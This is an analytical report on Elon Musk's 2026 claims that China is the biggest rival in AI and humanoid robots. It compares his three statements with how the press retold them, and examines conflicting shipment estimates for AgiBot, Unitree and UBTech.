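# Elon Musk's claim that China is the biggest rival in AI and robotics

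## What Musk said about China, and when

Elon Musk runs two American companies that compete with Chinese ones. Tesla makes electric cars and is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot. SpaceX launches rockets and, since 2026, has also made AI models. The claim that China is "by far" the biggest rival in both AI and robotics appeared in August 2026 in reports such as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Calls China 'By Far' the Biggest AI and Robotics Rival* (2026). The claim combines two remarks Musk made almost seven months apart about different products, one about robots on a Tesla investor call in January and one about AI in a short post on X. At Tesla's annual meeting in December, he made a narrower claim, about manufacturing alone.

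Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023 and released its language model, Grok, the same year. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX acquired xAI early in 2026, renamed the business SpaceXAI and went public, telling investors that AI was essential to its future value. Tesla had also invested in xAI in January.

A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body and arms and moves on legs, though some counts include robots on wheels. An industrial robot is a programmable factory arm or similar machine that usually stays in one place and does a narrow set of tasks. Each joint of a humanoid needs an actuator, a unit that combines a motor and sensors with either gears or a screw. Chinese policy documents use the term embodied AI for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. One common form is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written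 instruction into robot movements. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, which an audience can easily mistake for autonomy.

Shipments are research firms' estimates of how many robots makers deliver to customers in a given period. Production and installations are different counts, and a company can build many robots that no customer receives. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Export controls are government rules that restrict selling or supplying listed technology abroad.

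In 2021, according to International Business Times, Musk described China's carmakers as the "most competitive in the world". By April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he expected Tesla to stay first in robots but worried that Chinese companies would fill the places behind it in the world's top ten. In August 2025 he wrote on X that xAI's main competitor was China rather than the Silicon Valley firms. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI challenge* (2025) gives his reasons as China's electricity supply and its strength in making hardware.

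### The January earnings call

Musk made the statement about robots on 28 January 2026, during Tesla's live webcast on its fourth-quarter results (Tesla, 2026). An analyst from the investment bank Canaccord mentioned the many new humanoid startups, especially Chinese ones, and asked what would keep Tesla ahead of them. Musk began his answer by claiming that "by far the biggest competition for humanoid robots will be from China", according to the transcript on the software company VectorShift's site.

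Musk's reasons were that China scales up manufacturing extremely well and is good at AI. As evidence of its AI ability, he cited the models that Chinese developers give away, which he said were already good and kept improving. He said Tesla knew of no significant competitors outside China, and added that people elsewhere tend to underestimate the country.

Musk nevertheless predicted that Optimus would be more capable than any Chinese robot Tesla knew of, and he named three areas where it would lead: real-world intelligence, electromechanical dexterity and, above all, hand design. He then said the three hardest things to achieve in building humanoids were a hand with the dexterity and freedom of movement of a human one, AI that can cope with the real world, and production at scale. He thought Tesla was the only company with all three in place.

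Musk uses "AI" in two senses in this answer. When he credits China with being good at it, he points to freely available models, which are mostly language models that answer questions and write code. When he claims the lead for Tesla, he means software that lets a machine find its way around a room and pick things up. A country could be very strong in the first and mediocre in the second, so the free models are weaker evidence about robots than he suggests. His third component, scaling production, also seems odd because earlier in the same call he had described Optimus as still in research and development. A company at that stage has not yet shown that it can scale production of a robot, even if it has done so with cars.

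Musk said fairly clearly that he expected the toughest competition to come from China and that he expected Tesla to beat it. When he called China the "biggest competitor", he did not mean that it was ahead.

### The August post on X

In July Musk spoke more broadly about China and AI, telling Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, that there was a "good chance" of China leading the world in AI. According to the summary in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026), a shortage of computing power was holding China back for the moment. Taibo's *Elon Musk said that there is no rival in hardware manufacturing* (2026), which is written in rough English, seems to report that on SpaceX's results call in early August he ranked SpaceX and Tesla as the two strongest hardware companies on Earth, with China as a possible exception.

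The post that made the headlines was a reply in a discussion about rockets. That week, the private Chinese company LandSpace had landed the first stage of its Zhuque-3 rocket on legs, a step towards the reusable rockets that SpaceX has long dominated. Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, cited a tweet of Musk's from December 2011 and declared that it had come true. In it, Musk wrote that SpaceX had Boeing, Lockheed and the European and Russian launchers "near checkmate", and added, "End game is all about China." He went on to argue that no existing rocket, including SpaceX's, would be good enough until rockets became fully reusable.

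*全球首富马斯克：在AI领域，中国是迄今最强竞争对手* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), dates Roemmele's post to 19 August and Musk's reply to 20 August. Webull's *Elon Musk Says China Is ‘By Far’ Strongest AI Competitor* gives the English text: "China is also by far the strongest competitor in AI". The word "also" extends the point from rockets to AI. In that sentence, Musk doesn't mention robots, factories or Tesla, or give any reasons.

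Musk also did not say in the new post whose competitor China is. The 2011 tweet was a list of SpaceX's rivals, and a year before the new post Musk had called China the main competitor of xAI, so he may well have meant SpaceX's AI business. But his interview with The Economist, a month before the post, was about countries. Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) also reported that in July Musk had called Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, "obviously currently the leader in AI". If the current leader is an American company, then "strongest competitor" must refer either to countries or to the rival Musk fears most in the long run.

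Chinese models should be compared with Grok if Musk meant that China is SpaceXAI's competitor, but with the best American models if he meant that it is America's. The second test is much harder for China to pass.

### The December shareholder meeting

Tesla held its 2026 annual meeting on 3 December at its factory near Austin, Texas. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) describes Musk's re-election to the board, which was little in doubt, and several targets for robotaxis, robots and chips. One shareholder asked about Optimus's competitors. The fullest account of the exchange is *马斯克谈机器人竞争最大对手* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). It gives the gist of what Musk said in English but not his exact words.

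The shareholder asked whether any American robot company, leaving Chinese ones aside, could raise its output enough to compete with Tesla. Musk replied that he had not yet seen a company outside China that could, and that as far as he knew, everyone who could compete with Tesla on manufacturing scale was Chinese. He did not rule out others solving the technical and production problems one day.

He also said that he meant no hostility to China and that Tesla simply wanted to make things in the United States. China, he said, was good at manufacturing and valued it highly, while Americans had long undervalued it. *马斯克：特斯拉机器人的竞争对手，只在中国* (2026), from the financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), adds that he urged people to go and see China. He said that producing Optimus in volume would be at least ten times as hard as designing the prototype, and in some respects a hundred times. He hoped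 to reach volume production around the end of 2027.

This is the most cautious of the three statements and the easiest to test. Musk limited it to manufacturing at scale and to what he knew, and he allowed for exceptions later. A single non-Chinese company building humanoids in large numbers would refute it. It has very little bearing on whose robots are better.

In all three cases, someone else had raised China first. The Canaccord analyst asked about Chinese startups, Roemmele reposted a tweet about China, and the shareholder assumed Chinese manufacturers were strong and asked about everyone else. Musk has volunteered similar views often enough that he surely holds them. But he wasn't ranking all his rivals from scratch in these cases, and the way others raised the subject may partly explain why he said "by far".

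### How the press retold it

The International Business Times ran its headline on 20 August, the date of the X post. The page's summary line has Musk citing China's "manufacturing scale and AI capabilities", both reasons he gave on the January call. The article's body dates the robot remarks to January, but a reader who saw only the headline would think Musk had just made a single judgment about AI and robots together.

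Webull's story and Simply Wall St's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Flags China AI And Rocket Threat* (2026), an article for investors, instead paired AI with rockets, which is closer to what Musk was answering. Simply Wall St's headline, however, presented Musk's remark as a warning from SpaceX.

Some press reports also changed the wording of the January quotation. The VectorShift transcript keeps the false starts and repetitions of live speech, a good sign that nobody tidied it, and the investment site Barchart quotes the opening claim in the same words. The car news site EVMagz smooths some phrases but stays close to the transcript. The International Business Times, which credits part of its account to CnEVPost, a site about Chinese electric cars, quotes some sentences that match the transcript and others that don't. Those that don't match read like a paraphrase that somebody later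 put in quotation marks, perhaps after translation into Chinese and back, though this is only a guess. *Musk Says China Has Become the Biggest Competitor*, from the Chinese car industry site Gasgoo, gives a fourth English version.

| Point | Transcript | Press version |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | "by far the biggest competition for humanoid robots will be from China" | "China will be by far the biggest competitor in the humanoid robot market" (International Business Times) |
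| Manufacturing | "incredibly good at scaling manufacturing" | "extremely good at scaling and manufacturing" (International Business Times) |
| Free Chinese AI models | "actually quite good, and they keep getting better" | "excellent free models that keep improving" (EVMagz) |
| Underestimating China | "China's an ass kicker next level" | "China's next level" (EVMagz and International Business Times) |
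| Optimus against Chinese robots | "will be much more capable" | "is more capable" (Gasgoo) |

Most of these changes are harmless. Changing "quite good" to "excellent" makes Musk sound slightly more impressed than he was. Gasgoo's change of tense is more serious, because it turns Musk's forecast about a robot still in development into a claim that Tesla was already ahead in January 2026.

Reports also differ on when Musk commented on Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker with its own humanoid robot. He called the robot "not bad" and predicted that Tesla and Chinese companies would dominate the market. The International Business Times puts this directly after its quotations from the earnings call, as if he had said it there, but he did not mention Xpeng in that answer. EVMagz links the comment to Xpeng's unveiling of the robot the previous November, which is more plausible.

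Chinese coverage was mostly pleased and sometimes imprecise. After the January call, Gasgoo wrote of a rising "Chinese contingent" of robot makers and a Tesla counteroffensive against them. It also called this the first time Musk had so explicitly made China the top competitor in humanoids, which is hard to reconcile with his top-ten remark of April 2025. In August, IT Home opened its report by saying Musk had named China as the strongest competitor of SpaceXAI. His sentence does not mention that company, though the report's headline and last paragraph get his wording right. IT Home also overstated the 2011 tweet, turning "near checkmate" into a prediction that SpaceX would defeat its Western and Russian rivals before a final showdown with China.

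On 22 August the SpaceXAI version appeared again in 环球网's *马斯克：AI领域中国是SpaceX AI迄今最强竞争对手* (2026), a brief item from Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the state-run Global Times. The item also said that SpaceXAI had not yet disclosed how it would bring its models to market, which is odd because the company makes Grok. By 27 August a fund manager was using the post in marketing. 新浪网's *全球AI格局生变！马斯克直言中国为最强竞争对手* (2026) carries the promotion, which calls Musk's words a startling prophecy, asks what they mean for ordinary investors and offers followers cash gifts.

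Reports of Musk's December answer differ the most. Wallstreetcn's headline was that Tesla's robot rivals are only in China. 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*, written for the technology outlet QbitAI, covered the same meeting under a headline in which Musk says he has no rivals anywhere in the world. The article makes a vague exception for some promising outside suppliers but omits the Chinese robot makers Musk had singled out. DoNews' *马斯克在特斯拉股东大会盛赞中国制造业优势* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Musk credited China with a global lead in the mass production of robots, which is a stronger claim than the Phoenix account supports. The Phoenix account deserves the most weight because it alone gives the shareholder's question along with the answer.

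### What Musk has at stake

Musk has reasons to speak well of China. Tesla has built cars in Shanghai since 2019, both for Chinese buyers and for export, and it depends on the goodwill of Chinese authorities. In April 2025 he said that Chinese restrictions on rare earth magnets had affected Optimus and that he hoped for a license to use them. According to Fortune, Beijing had put export controls on seven rare earth minerals in response to American tariffs.

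Tesla also wants to sell its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, to Chinese car owners, but the timetable has slipped more than once. 刘 (2026) traces the delays in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a report for National Business Daily. In January Musk expected Chinese approval in February. In May Tesla added China to its list of markets for the supervised version, but left the further rollout unclear. At the December meeting he hoped for approval within the month. A day later DoNews reported that Tesla was sending some supervised functions to newer cars in mainland China, while the full package, at 64,000 yuan (about $9,000), was still marked as coming soon. Musk had little to gain by insulting Chinese industry in public while seeking this approval, which is consistent with his assurance that he meant no hostility.

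He has at least as much at stake in what investors believe about robots. Tesla was worth about $1.68 trillion when trading closed on the day of the meeting. CNN's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) describes a bet that the company's growth will come from humanoid robots rather than cars. Musk has said that Optimus could add $25 trillion to Tesla's value, according to Barchart, and 克雷西 reports that he expects it to bring in about 80% of revenue in the long run. The pay award that shareholders approved for him in November 2025 sets a target of $8.5 trillion for Tesla's market value, about five times the present figure, and its milestones include a million Optimus robots in use, as the industry newsletter EVwire reported.

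By naming China as the only serious rival, Musk implies to investors that the market is large enough for a whole country to pursue and that no other American robot company matters. The claim also supports the case for spending heavily on production in the United States. On the January call, Musk argued that Tesla needed its own chip factory, partly because of geopolitical risk. Tesla and SpaceX are now discussing a merger but have not reached an agreement. If they merge, shareholders in the combined company will have a financial stake in both halves of the August headline.

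However, people promoting a stock do not usually volunteer that the company's toughest competition is still to come, and Musk had said much the same about Chinese carmakers when doing so did not obviously help Tesla. His interests are therefore a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it.

Checking the claim means asking three questions about robots, AI models, data centres and the other areas: who produces more now, whose product works better, and who controls the parts, materials, chips and electricity needed for production. Musk's remarks about manufacturing are essentially about current output, and his December statement made no other claim. On quality, he expects Tesla to have the better humanoids. He named China as the strongest competitor in AI models without saying that its models were better. He said least about control of inputs in the three statements, though it has already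 affected Tesla's supply of magnets and will affect the company again if Optimus succeeds. By 克雷西's figures, a million of the robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gears inside the joints, which is six times what the whole world makes today.

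## AgiBot and Unitree: how many humanoid robots China makes

In December, Musk said that everyone able to compete with Tesla on manufacturing scale was Chinese. AgiBot, based in Shanghai, and Unitree, based in Hangzhou, fitted that description best. Together they made between 55% and 75% of the humanoid robots that the industry shipped in the first half of 2026. The range is wide because research firms disagree about how many robots were shipped and, to some extent, about what counts as a humanoid robot.

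### AgiBot

Peng Zhihui, a former Huawei engineer, co-founded AgiBot in 2023. The company sells robots of different shapes. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) lists a full-size humanoid called Yuanzheng, a half-size one called Lingxi, a wheeled robot called Jingling and a four-legged one called Kutuo. Counterpoint Research (2026), a firm that tracks technology markets, calls the first three the A, X and G series.

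Most of AgiBot's robots are small or on wheels. It shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, only 1,300 of them full-size, according to another research firm, IDC (cited in CGTN, 2026). The half-size X2 comes in versions for shows, guiding visitors, teaching and collecting training data, and Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances use it widely. AgiBot also has its own rental service, Sharebot.

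AgiBot shipped more robots in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to every count that names it, with estimates for the half-year ranging from 8,400 to 9,700. Peng announced in October that the company's revenue for those six months was close to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), compared with 1.05 billion for all of 2025. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reported the announcement but gave no profit figure. If all of that revenue had come from these robots, each would have brought in a little over 200,000 yuan (about $31,000). The average price must be somewhat lower, because AgiBot also sells four-legged robots and services.

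### Unitree and its stock market listing

Unitree was founded in 2016 and became known for its four-legged robots. Humanoids overtook them only in 2025, when they brought in over 51% of revenue, according to the company's prospectus as reported in I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Its main humanoid, the G1, is about 1.3 metres tall and went on sale in 2024 at 99,000 yuan (about $14,000 at the time). A smaller and simpler model, the R1, followed in 2025 at 39,900 yuan. According to Counterpoint Research, the G1 accounts for most of Unitree's volume, and the company is strongest in research and education, where buyers want a robot they can program themselves.

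Unlike many robot startups, Unitree makes money. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) puts its revenue at nearly 1.7 billion yuan in 2025 and about 1.15 billion in the first half of 2026, up 48.5% on a year earlier. Growth then sped up. Global Times reported revenue of 1.817 billion yuan and net profit of 387 million for the first nine months of 2026, a margin of about 21%.

Unitree's humanoid shipments rose much faster than its revenue. They grew by 170% in the first half, according to an estimate reported by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Slower growth in four-legged robots may explain part of the gap, but Unitree must also have been earning a good deal less from each humanoid than before.

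In the summer of 2026 Unitree listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. A Yicai headline on 27 August reported that its market value had fallen by nearly 200 billion yuan. That is more than a hundred times Unitree's 2025 revenue. Investors had evidently been betting that humanoids would become widespread. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Xinhua that the listing would make profitability the ultimate test for the industry. AgiBot was also preparing to list, according to humanoid.guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*.

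### The counts for the first half of 2026

At least five totals for humanoid robots shipped or sold in the first half of 2026 have been published, and the highest is nearly twice the lowest. The lowest is the research firm Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 19,100 worldwide, summarised in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry body, claimed that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that claim but is somewhat sceptical of everyone's figures. EconoTimes' *Chinese Companies Lead First-Half Humanoid Robot Revenue Rankings* (2026) gives the highest total, 36,000 robots sold worldwide.

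Three of the five include figures for AgiBot and Unitree. IDC's figure for Unitree comes from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Subtracting the two companies' figures from the total gives the number of robots everyone else made.

| Research firm | Worldwide | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
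| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint roughly agree on how many robots came from the smaller makers. Forbes pointed out that they also rank the same five companies in the same order: AgiBot, Unitree, Galbot, UBTech and Leju. IDC finds about twice as many robots from the smaller makers as those two firms do, and fewer from Unitree than either of them.

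Different definitions of a humanoid probably explain the first gap but not the second. The G1 walks on two legs and would count as a humanoid under almost any definition, yet estimates of Unitree's shipments range from 5,000 to 7,000. If humanoids still made up half of Unitree's revenue, average revenue per humanoid would be about 82,000 yuan on Counterpoint's count and 115,000 on IDC's. The G1's launch price lies between the two, so the company's accounts don't show which count is right. The research firms may have different information about what Unitree sold through distributors or when it delivered the robots, but this is a guess.

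### Why the counts differ

#### Wheels

Several Chinese makers put a human-like torso and arms on a wheeled base, which is cheaper and steadier than legs. Whether such machines count as humanoids became a public dispute in January, when IDC ranked AgiBot first for 2025. Unitree replied the same day that it had shipped over 5,500 humanoids, excluding wheeled robots with two arms, which was more than IDC's figure for AgiBot. AgiBot's total includes wheeled models, so by Unitree's definition, Unitree was the largest maker of 2025 by a wider margin than the two numbers suggest.

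Whether wheeled robots count seems to matter less to the disagreement among the research firms. Galbot builds its robots on wheels, and Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global both rank it third, so both evidently count them. IDC probably does too, since *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) describes IDC's market as including machines that are only partly human in form.

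#### Size

Small, cheap robots are a more likely reason for IDC's higher total. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), the fullest account of IDC's release, is in Chinese and describes a new class of small humanoids that makers sell online to families, to teach children or keep people company. IDC also lists Booster Robotics, which makes small humanoids, among the leading companies, but the other two firms do not include it in their top five.

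The revenue figures also suggest that the EconoTimes total includes many cheap robots. Its 36,000 robots brought in only $540 million, or $15,000 each, whereas IDC's 25,000 brought in over $740 million, or just under $30,000 each.

This also makes average prices hard to interpret. Koetsier reports that the average in IDC's data fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, and takes this as a sign that robots are becoming more affordable. But IDC's totals for 2025, about $440 million for 18,000 robots, give an average of roughly $24,000. Unless IDC has since revised those totals, the average fell steeply in late 2025 and then rose. A change in the mix of large and small robots could explain this even if no maker changed its prices.

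#### Orders, production and delivery

A company can announce how many robots it has sold, built or delivered, and the press tends to treat these figures as the same thing. Tarre reported that, by IDC's estimate for 2025, cumulative orders had passed 35,000 but makers had shipped only about 18,000 robots. EconoTimes also gives 35,000 as the 2025 sales figure. This may be a coincidence, or somebody may have counted orders as sales.

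AgiBot can't have shipped more robots than it has built, and it said it had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September. Adding its 2025 shipments to Counterpoint's estimates for the first three quarters of 2026 gives about 19,500. That leaves only about 500 for unsold stock, robots AgiBot kept and those it shipped before 2025, so Counterpoint's estimate for AgiBot is, if anything, more likely to be too high than too low.

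#### Robots that makers keep for themselves

Some robots stay with the company that made them, where they serve as prototypes, collect training data or work in its factory. Counts of deliveries to customers exclude these robots, but counts of installations can include them.

The effect is clearest for companies that mostly use their own robots. Counterpoint estimated that Tesla had nearly 5% of the world's humanoid installations in 2025 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), but Omdia, another research firm, estimated that it had only 1% of shipments. Based on each firm's total, those shares equal almost 800 robots and about 130, respectively.

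#### Small makers

The Chinese alliance's count is harder to reconcile with the others. The CNMRA breakdown for 2025 credits Chinese companies with about 20,000 robots. Its figures for AgiBot and Unitree, over 5,000 each, match the other counts, so the whole difference is in the smaller companies. Omdia's total of about 13,000 leaves fewer than 3,000 robots for all other makers, including foreign ones, while the alliance counts 9,000 or 10,000 from the other Chinese makers alone.

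The alliance credits Leju, for example, with over 2,000 robots in 2025, while Counterpoint has Leju shipping 650 in the first half of 2026. The two sources probably counted different things, since otherwise Leju's business would have shrunk by a third or more in a year when nearly everyone else grew. The alliance may well know of small makers and local government orders that foreign analysts miss, but it also exists to promote the use of humanoids, and its members would like the industry to look big. Its figure of 30,000 is best treated as an upper estimate.

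### Made in China or sold in China

IDC said in its release that China had 77.9% of global shipments in the first half of 2026, or more than 19,000 robots. Many reports took this as the share made by Chinese companies. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), for instance, said that China had shipped them. If that were right, companies outside China would have made over 5,000 humanoids in six months, which would suggest that Tesla and its American rivals were making surprisingly many.

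The Chinese text in IT之家 attributes the 19,000 to the Chinese humanoid robot market, so the figure counts robots by where they went rather than who made them. Koetsier, using the same data, reports that Chinese customers took about 78% of the robots and Chinese makers supplied 95%. Smart Analytics Global makes the same distinction, with Chinese makers at over 97% of shipments and Chinese customers at over 85% of demand.

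Gasgoo reports that AgiBot had 35% of the world market and over 45% of the Chinese market. But 45% of the 19,000 robots sold in China is about 8,600, which is AgiBot's worldwide total. Either AgiBot sold almost nothing abroad or, more likely, someone calculated its Chinese share by dividing its worldwide shipments by China's domestic sales.

If Chinese makers shipped 95% of IDC's total and Chinese customers bought 78%, a rough estimate is that at least 4,000 Chinese humanoids went abroad in six months, around 18% of what China made. The same calculation with Smart Analytics Global's numbers gives a minimum of about 12%. The alliance's estimate for 2025 was higher, at 30%, with North America the largest destination. By all three estimates, the Chinese industry still depends mainly on domestic customers.

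### The third quarter

Counterpoint's figures for July to September appeared on 4 December, the day after Tesla's shareholder meeting. The Russian news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) reported them in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. The release included each company's share but not its units. The unit figures below, which are based on 16,000, are slightly low because that number is a minimum.

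| Maker | Share, third quarter | Units, third quarter | Average quarter, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 28.8% | 4,600 | 4,850 |
| Unitree | 26.1% | 4,200 | 3,500 |
| UBTech | 19.8% | 3,200 | 480 |
| Booster | 5.3% | 850 | below the top five |
| Galbot | 5.0% | 800 | 550 |
| All others | 15% | 2,400 | – |

AgiBot stayed first, but its share fell from 43% to under 29% because its shipments stayed flat while the market grew by almost half. UBTech, a Shenzhen company that sells mainly to factories, shipped more than three times as many robots this quarter as in the previous six months. It alone accounts for over half of the industry's growth compared with an average quarter in the first half of the year. However, 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese financial portal, attributes most of the growth to robots that serve people in parks, shops and other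 public places.

All five companies named in the table are Chinese, and together they made 85% of the robots, so China's share was at least that high. The top five in the first half, also all Chinese, had 86%. Chinese companies therefore made at least 32,500 of the 38,000 humanoids produced over the nine months. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley had forecast only around 28,000 for China in all of 2026.

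The real share is almost certainly higher, because the last row must include Leju and a dozen or so smaller Chinese makers. The minimum would be the true figure only if companies outside China had shipped 2,400 humanoids in three months. Smart Analytics Global found that they shipped fewer than 600 in the previous six months.

### What holds under every count

The totals for 2025 vary as much as those for 2026. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reported that Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted robots in place with users instead of shipments. The firm seems to treat the two as comparable, because its forecast of over 50,000 shipments in 2026 is growth of 210%, as it claims, only from a base of about 16,000. IDC's total was 18,000.

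In every series, the industry shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Chinese companies made the great majority. The lowest estimate of their share is 85%, from Counterpoint's top five and, for 2025, from a Barclays report cited by Fortune. The three firms that broke down the first half of 2026 by company all rank AgiBot first and Unitree second.

Many headline figures are less certain. Research firms put growth in the first half at 272%, nearly 300% or 432%, and the two leaders' combined market share at either three-quarters or not much more than half. Which company led in 2025 depends on whether robots on wheels count. Estimates of how many humanoids China makes in a year depend heavily on how many small companies and cheap robots they include.

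Of these definitions, size complicates Musk's claim the most. Tesla's Optimus is a full-size robot that walks on two legs, while most of the machines that give China its large lead in units are smaller, and many move on wheels. Full-size humanoids brought in 41.6% of the industry's revenue in 2025, CGTN reported, the largest share of any type, but they made up only a quarter of AgiBot's shipments. Counting only full-size walking robots would give a much smaller total and a fairer comparison with Tesla, but none of the firms' headline figures for 2026 are limited to them.

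## UBTech: what humanoid robots do in factories

China's large shipments of humanoid robots don't show whether the robots do useful work. UBTech is a good test case because it sells mainly to factories. Its Walker S robots also resemble Tesla's Optimus more than most Chinese humanoids do, because they are full-size and walk on two legs.

UBTech started in 2012 and later drew attention abroad with Alpha, a robot for education and entertainment, according to *UBTech*, a profile by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Full-size humanoids have become its main business only recently. They brought in 46.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 6.1% a year earlier, according to UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Household devices, such as smart cat litter boxes, still brought in a fifth. The company lost 339 million yuan (about $50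 million) in those six months.

### Jobs and customers

Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, says his team studied nearly a thousand companies and chose three kinds of factory work: loading and unloading machines, sorting, and stacking or unstacking boxes. In Yicai's *具身智能迎来落地关键期* (2026), an article tagged as advertising, he says they chose this work because it is repetitive, young people avoid it, staff leave often, and it is simple enough for today's robots.

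Walker S robots also do inspection. 环球网 describes one checking door locks at Nio and another carrying boxes in a warehouse at Zeekr, both carmakers. The article calls both jobs training, so the robots may do real work, but the factories don't yet have to rely on them. UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, says in the article that the company spent two years on such trials in electric car plants.

UBTech's new factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, shows which robots the company chooses for its own use. 张 and 刘 (2026) report in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* that humanoids there stack boxes, carry material and feed it to the line. Both models they name are from the wheeled Cruzr series. For assembly, the factory uses robot arms, lifting aids, driverless carts and an automatic system for tightening the 2,000 or more screws in each robot. The article mentions Walkers only as products. UBTech had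 good reason to show them at work, so it probably finds wheels more practical on a flat factory floor.

UBTech's customers include BYD, Geely, Foxconn, Airbus and the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. MERICS found that its partnerships with large technology companies had not gone beyond pilots and concept tests. Airbus, for example, acquired a single Walker S2, according to KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026*.

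### Orders, targets and deliveries

UBTech had over 800 million yuan of orders when it began mass deliveries of the Walker S2 in November 2025, according to the company release *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery* (AAP). Huanqiu put UBTech's humanoid orders for all of 2025 at over 1.4 billion yuan (about $200 million).

Orders are weak evidence that the robots are useful. Tam said manufacturers were racing to buy humanoids to avoid losing out to competitors, and that BYD might fall behind if Tesla put its own robots on the production line. A company that buys for this reason needs only to believe that the robots may work one day.

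UBTech's targets have risen quickly. In November 2025 it planned capacity for 5,000 industrial humanoids a year in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027. By January it wanted to produce 10,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research reported in August that management had raised its 2026 forecast for Walker S shipments from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. The shipment forecast is the most useful figure here because it covers only the Walker S series and counts robots that reach customers.

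UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about twenty times as many as a year earlier. Even if all of them were Walker S robots, the company would have needed to ship over 4,000 more by December to reach 5,000. That now looks possible, because Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter imply about 3,200 UBTech robots of all kinds. But some of those were probably wheeled Cruzrs, and others may have been U1s, the home companion robots that UBTech had planned to start delivering in mid-September.

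UBTech also claims to have sold 16,123 humanoids in the half-year, more than any other company in the world. 财讯网's *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026) repeats the claim. All but 921 of the robots were small ones that brought in about 2,150 yuan (about $320) each and are irrelevant to factory work.

Customers owed UBTech 1.84 billion yuan at the end of 2025, almost a full year's revenue, and some government-related buyers were late in paying, according to *优必选困局* (潮涌AI, 2026), a critical reading of the company's results. Losses on unpaid bills rose from 1.3 million yuan to 91 million in the first half. Late payment can have many causes and doesn't show that the robots failed, but 潮涌AI suggests that it helped push UBTech towards selling to households, and reports that Zhou now gives half his effort to the U1.

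### What the industry uses humanoids for

UBTech's focus on factories is unusual. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Counterpoint counted 22,000 robots in total, so only about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses. These include groups of AgiBot's wheeled G2 on production lines for electronics and car parts.

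This seems to conflict with another count, reported by TechNode, in which industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. TechNode's totals match those of Smart Analytics Global.

The figures most likely differ because of what counts as "commercial". Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to 37%. Reaching 70% would mean also counting about half of its largest group as commercial. This is easy to do, because a company that rents out dancing robots for shopping centre openings is a business. Counterpoint would class those robots as entertainment, while Smart Analytics Global may class them as commercial.

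Data production is also hard to classify. At robot data centres, people guide humanoids through tasks such as stacking boxes and record the movements to train AI models. UBTech and a national vocational education society have started a scheme called "Production Process Industrial Humanoid Data Collection Center" with 28 institutions. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to count its robots as industrial or as data production.

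The same ambiguity may affect UBTech's statement that over 80% of its full-size humanoids sold in 2025 went to industrial uses. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis said in January that most humanoids deployed in China were in government-sponsored research centres. Both could be right if UBTech counts robots that practise factory work in such centres as industrial.

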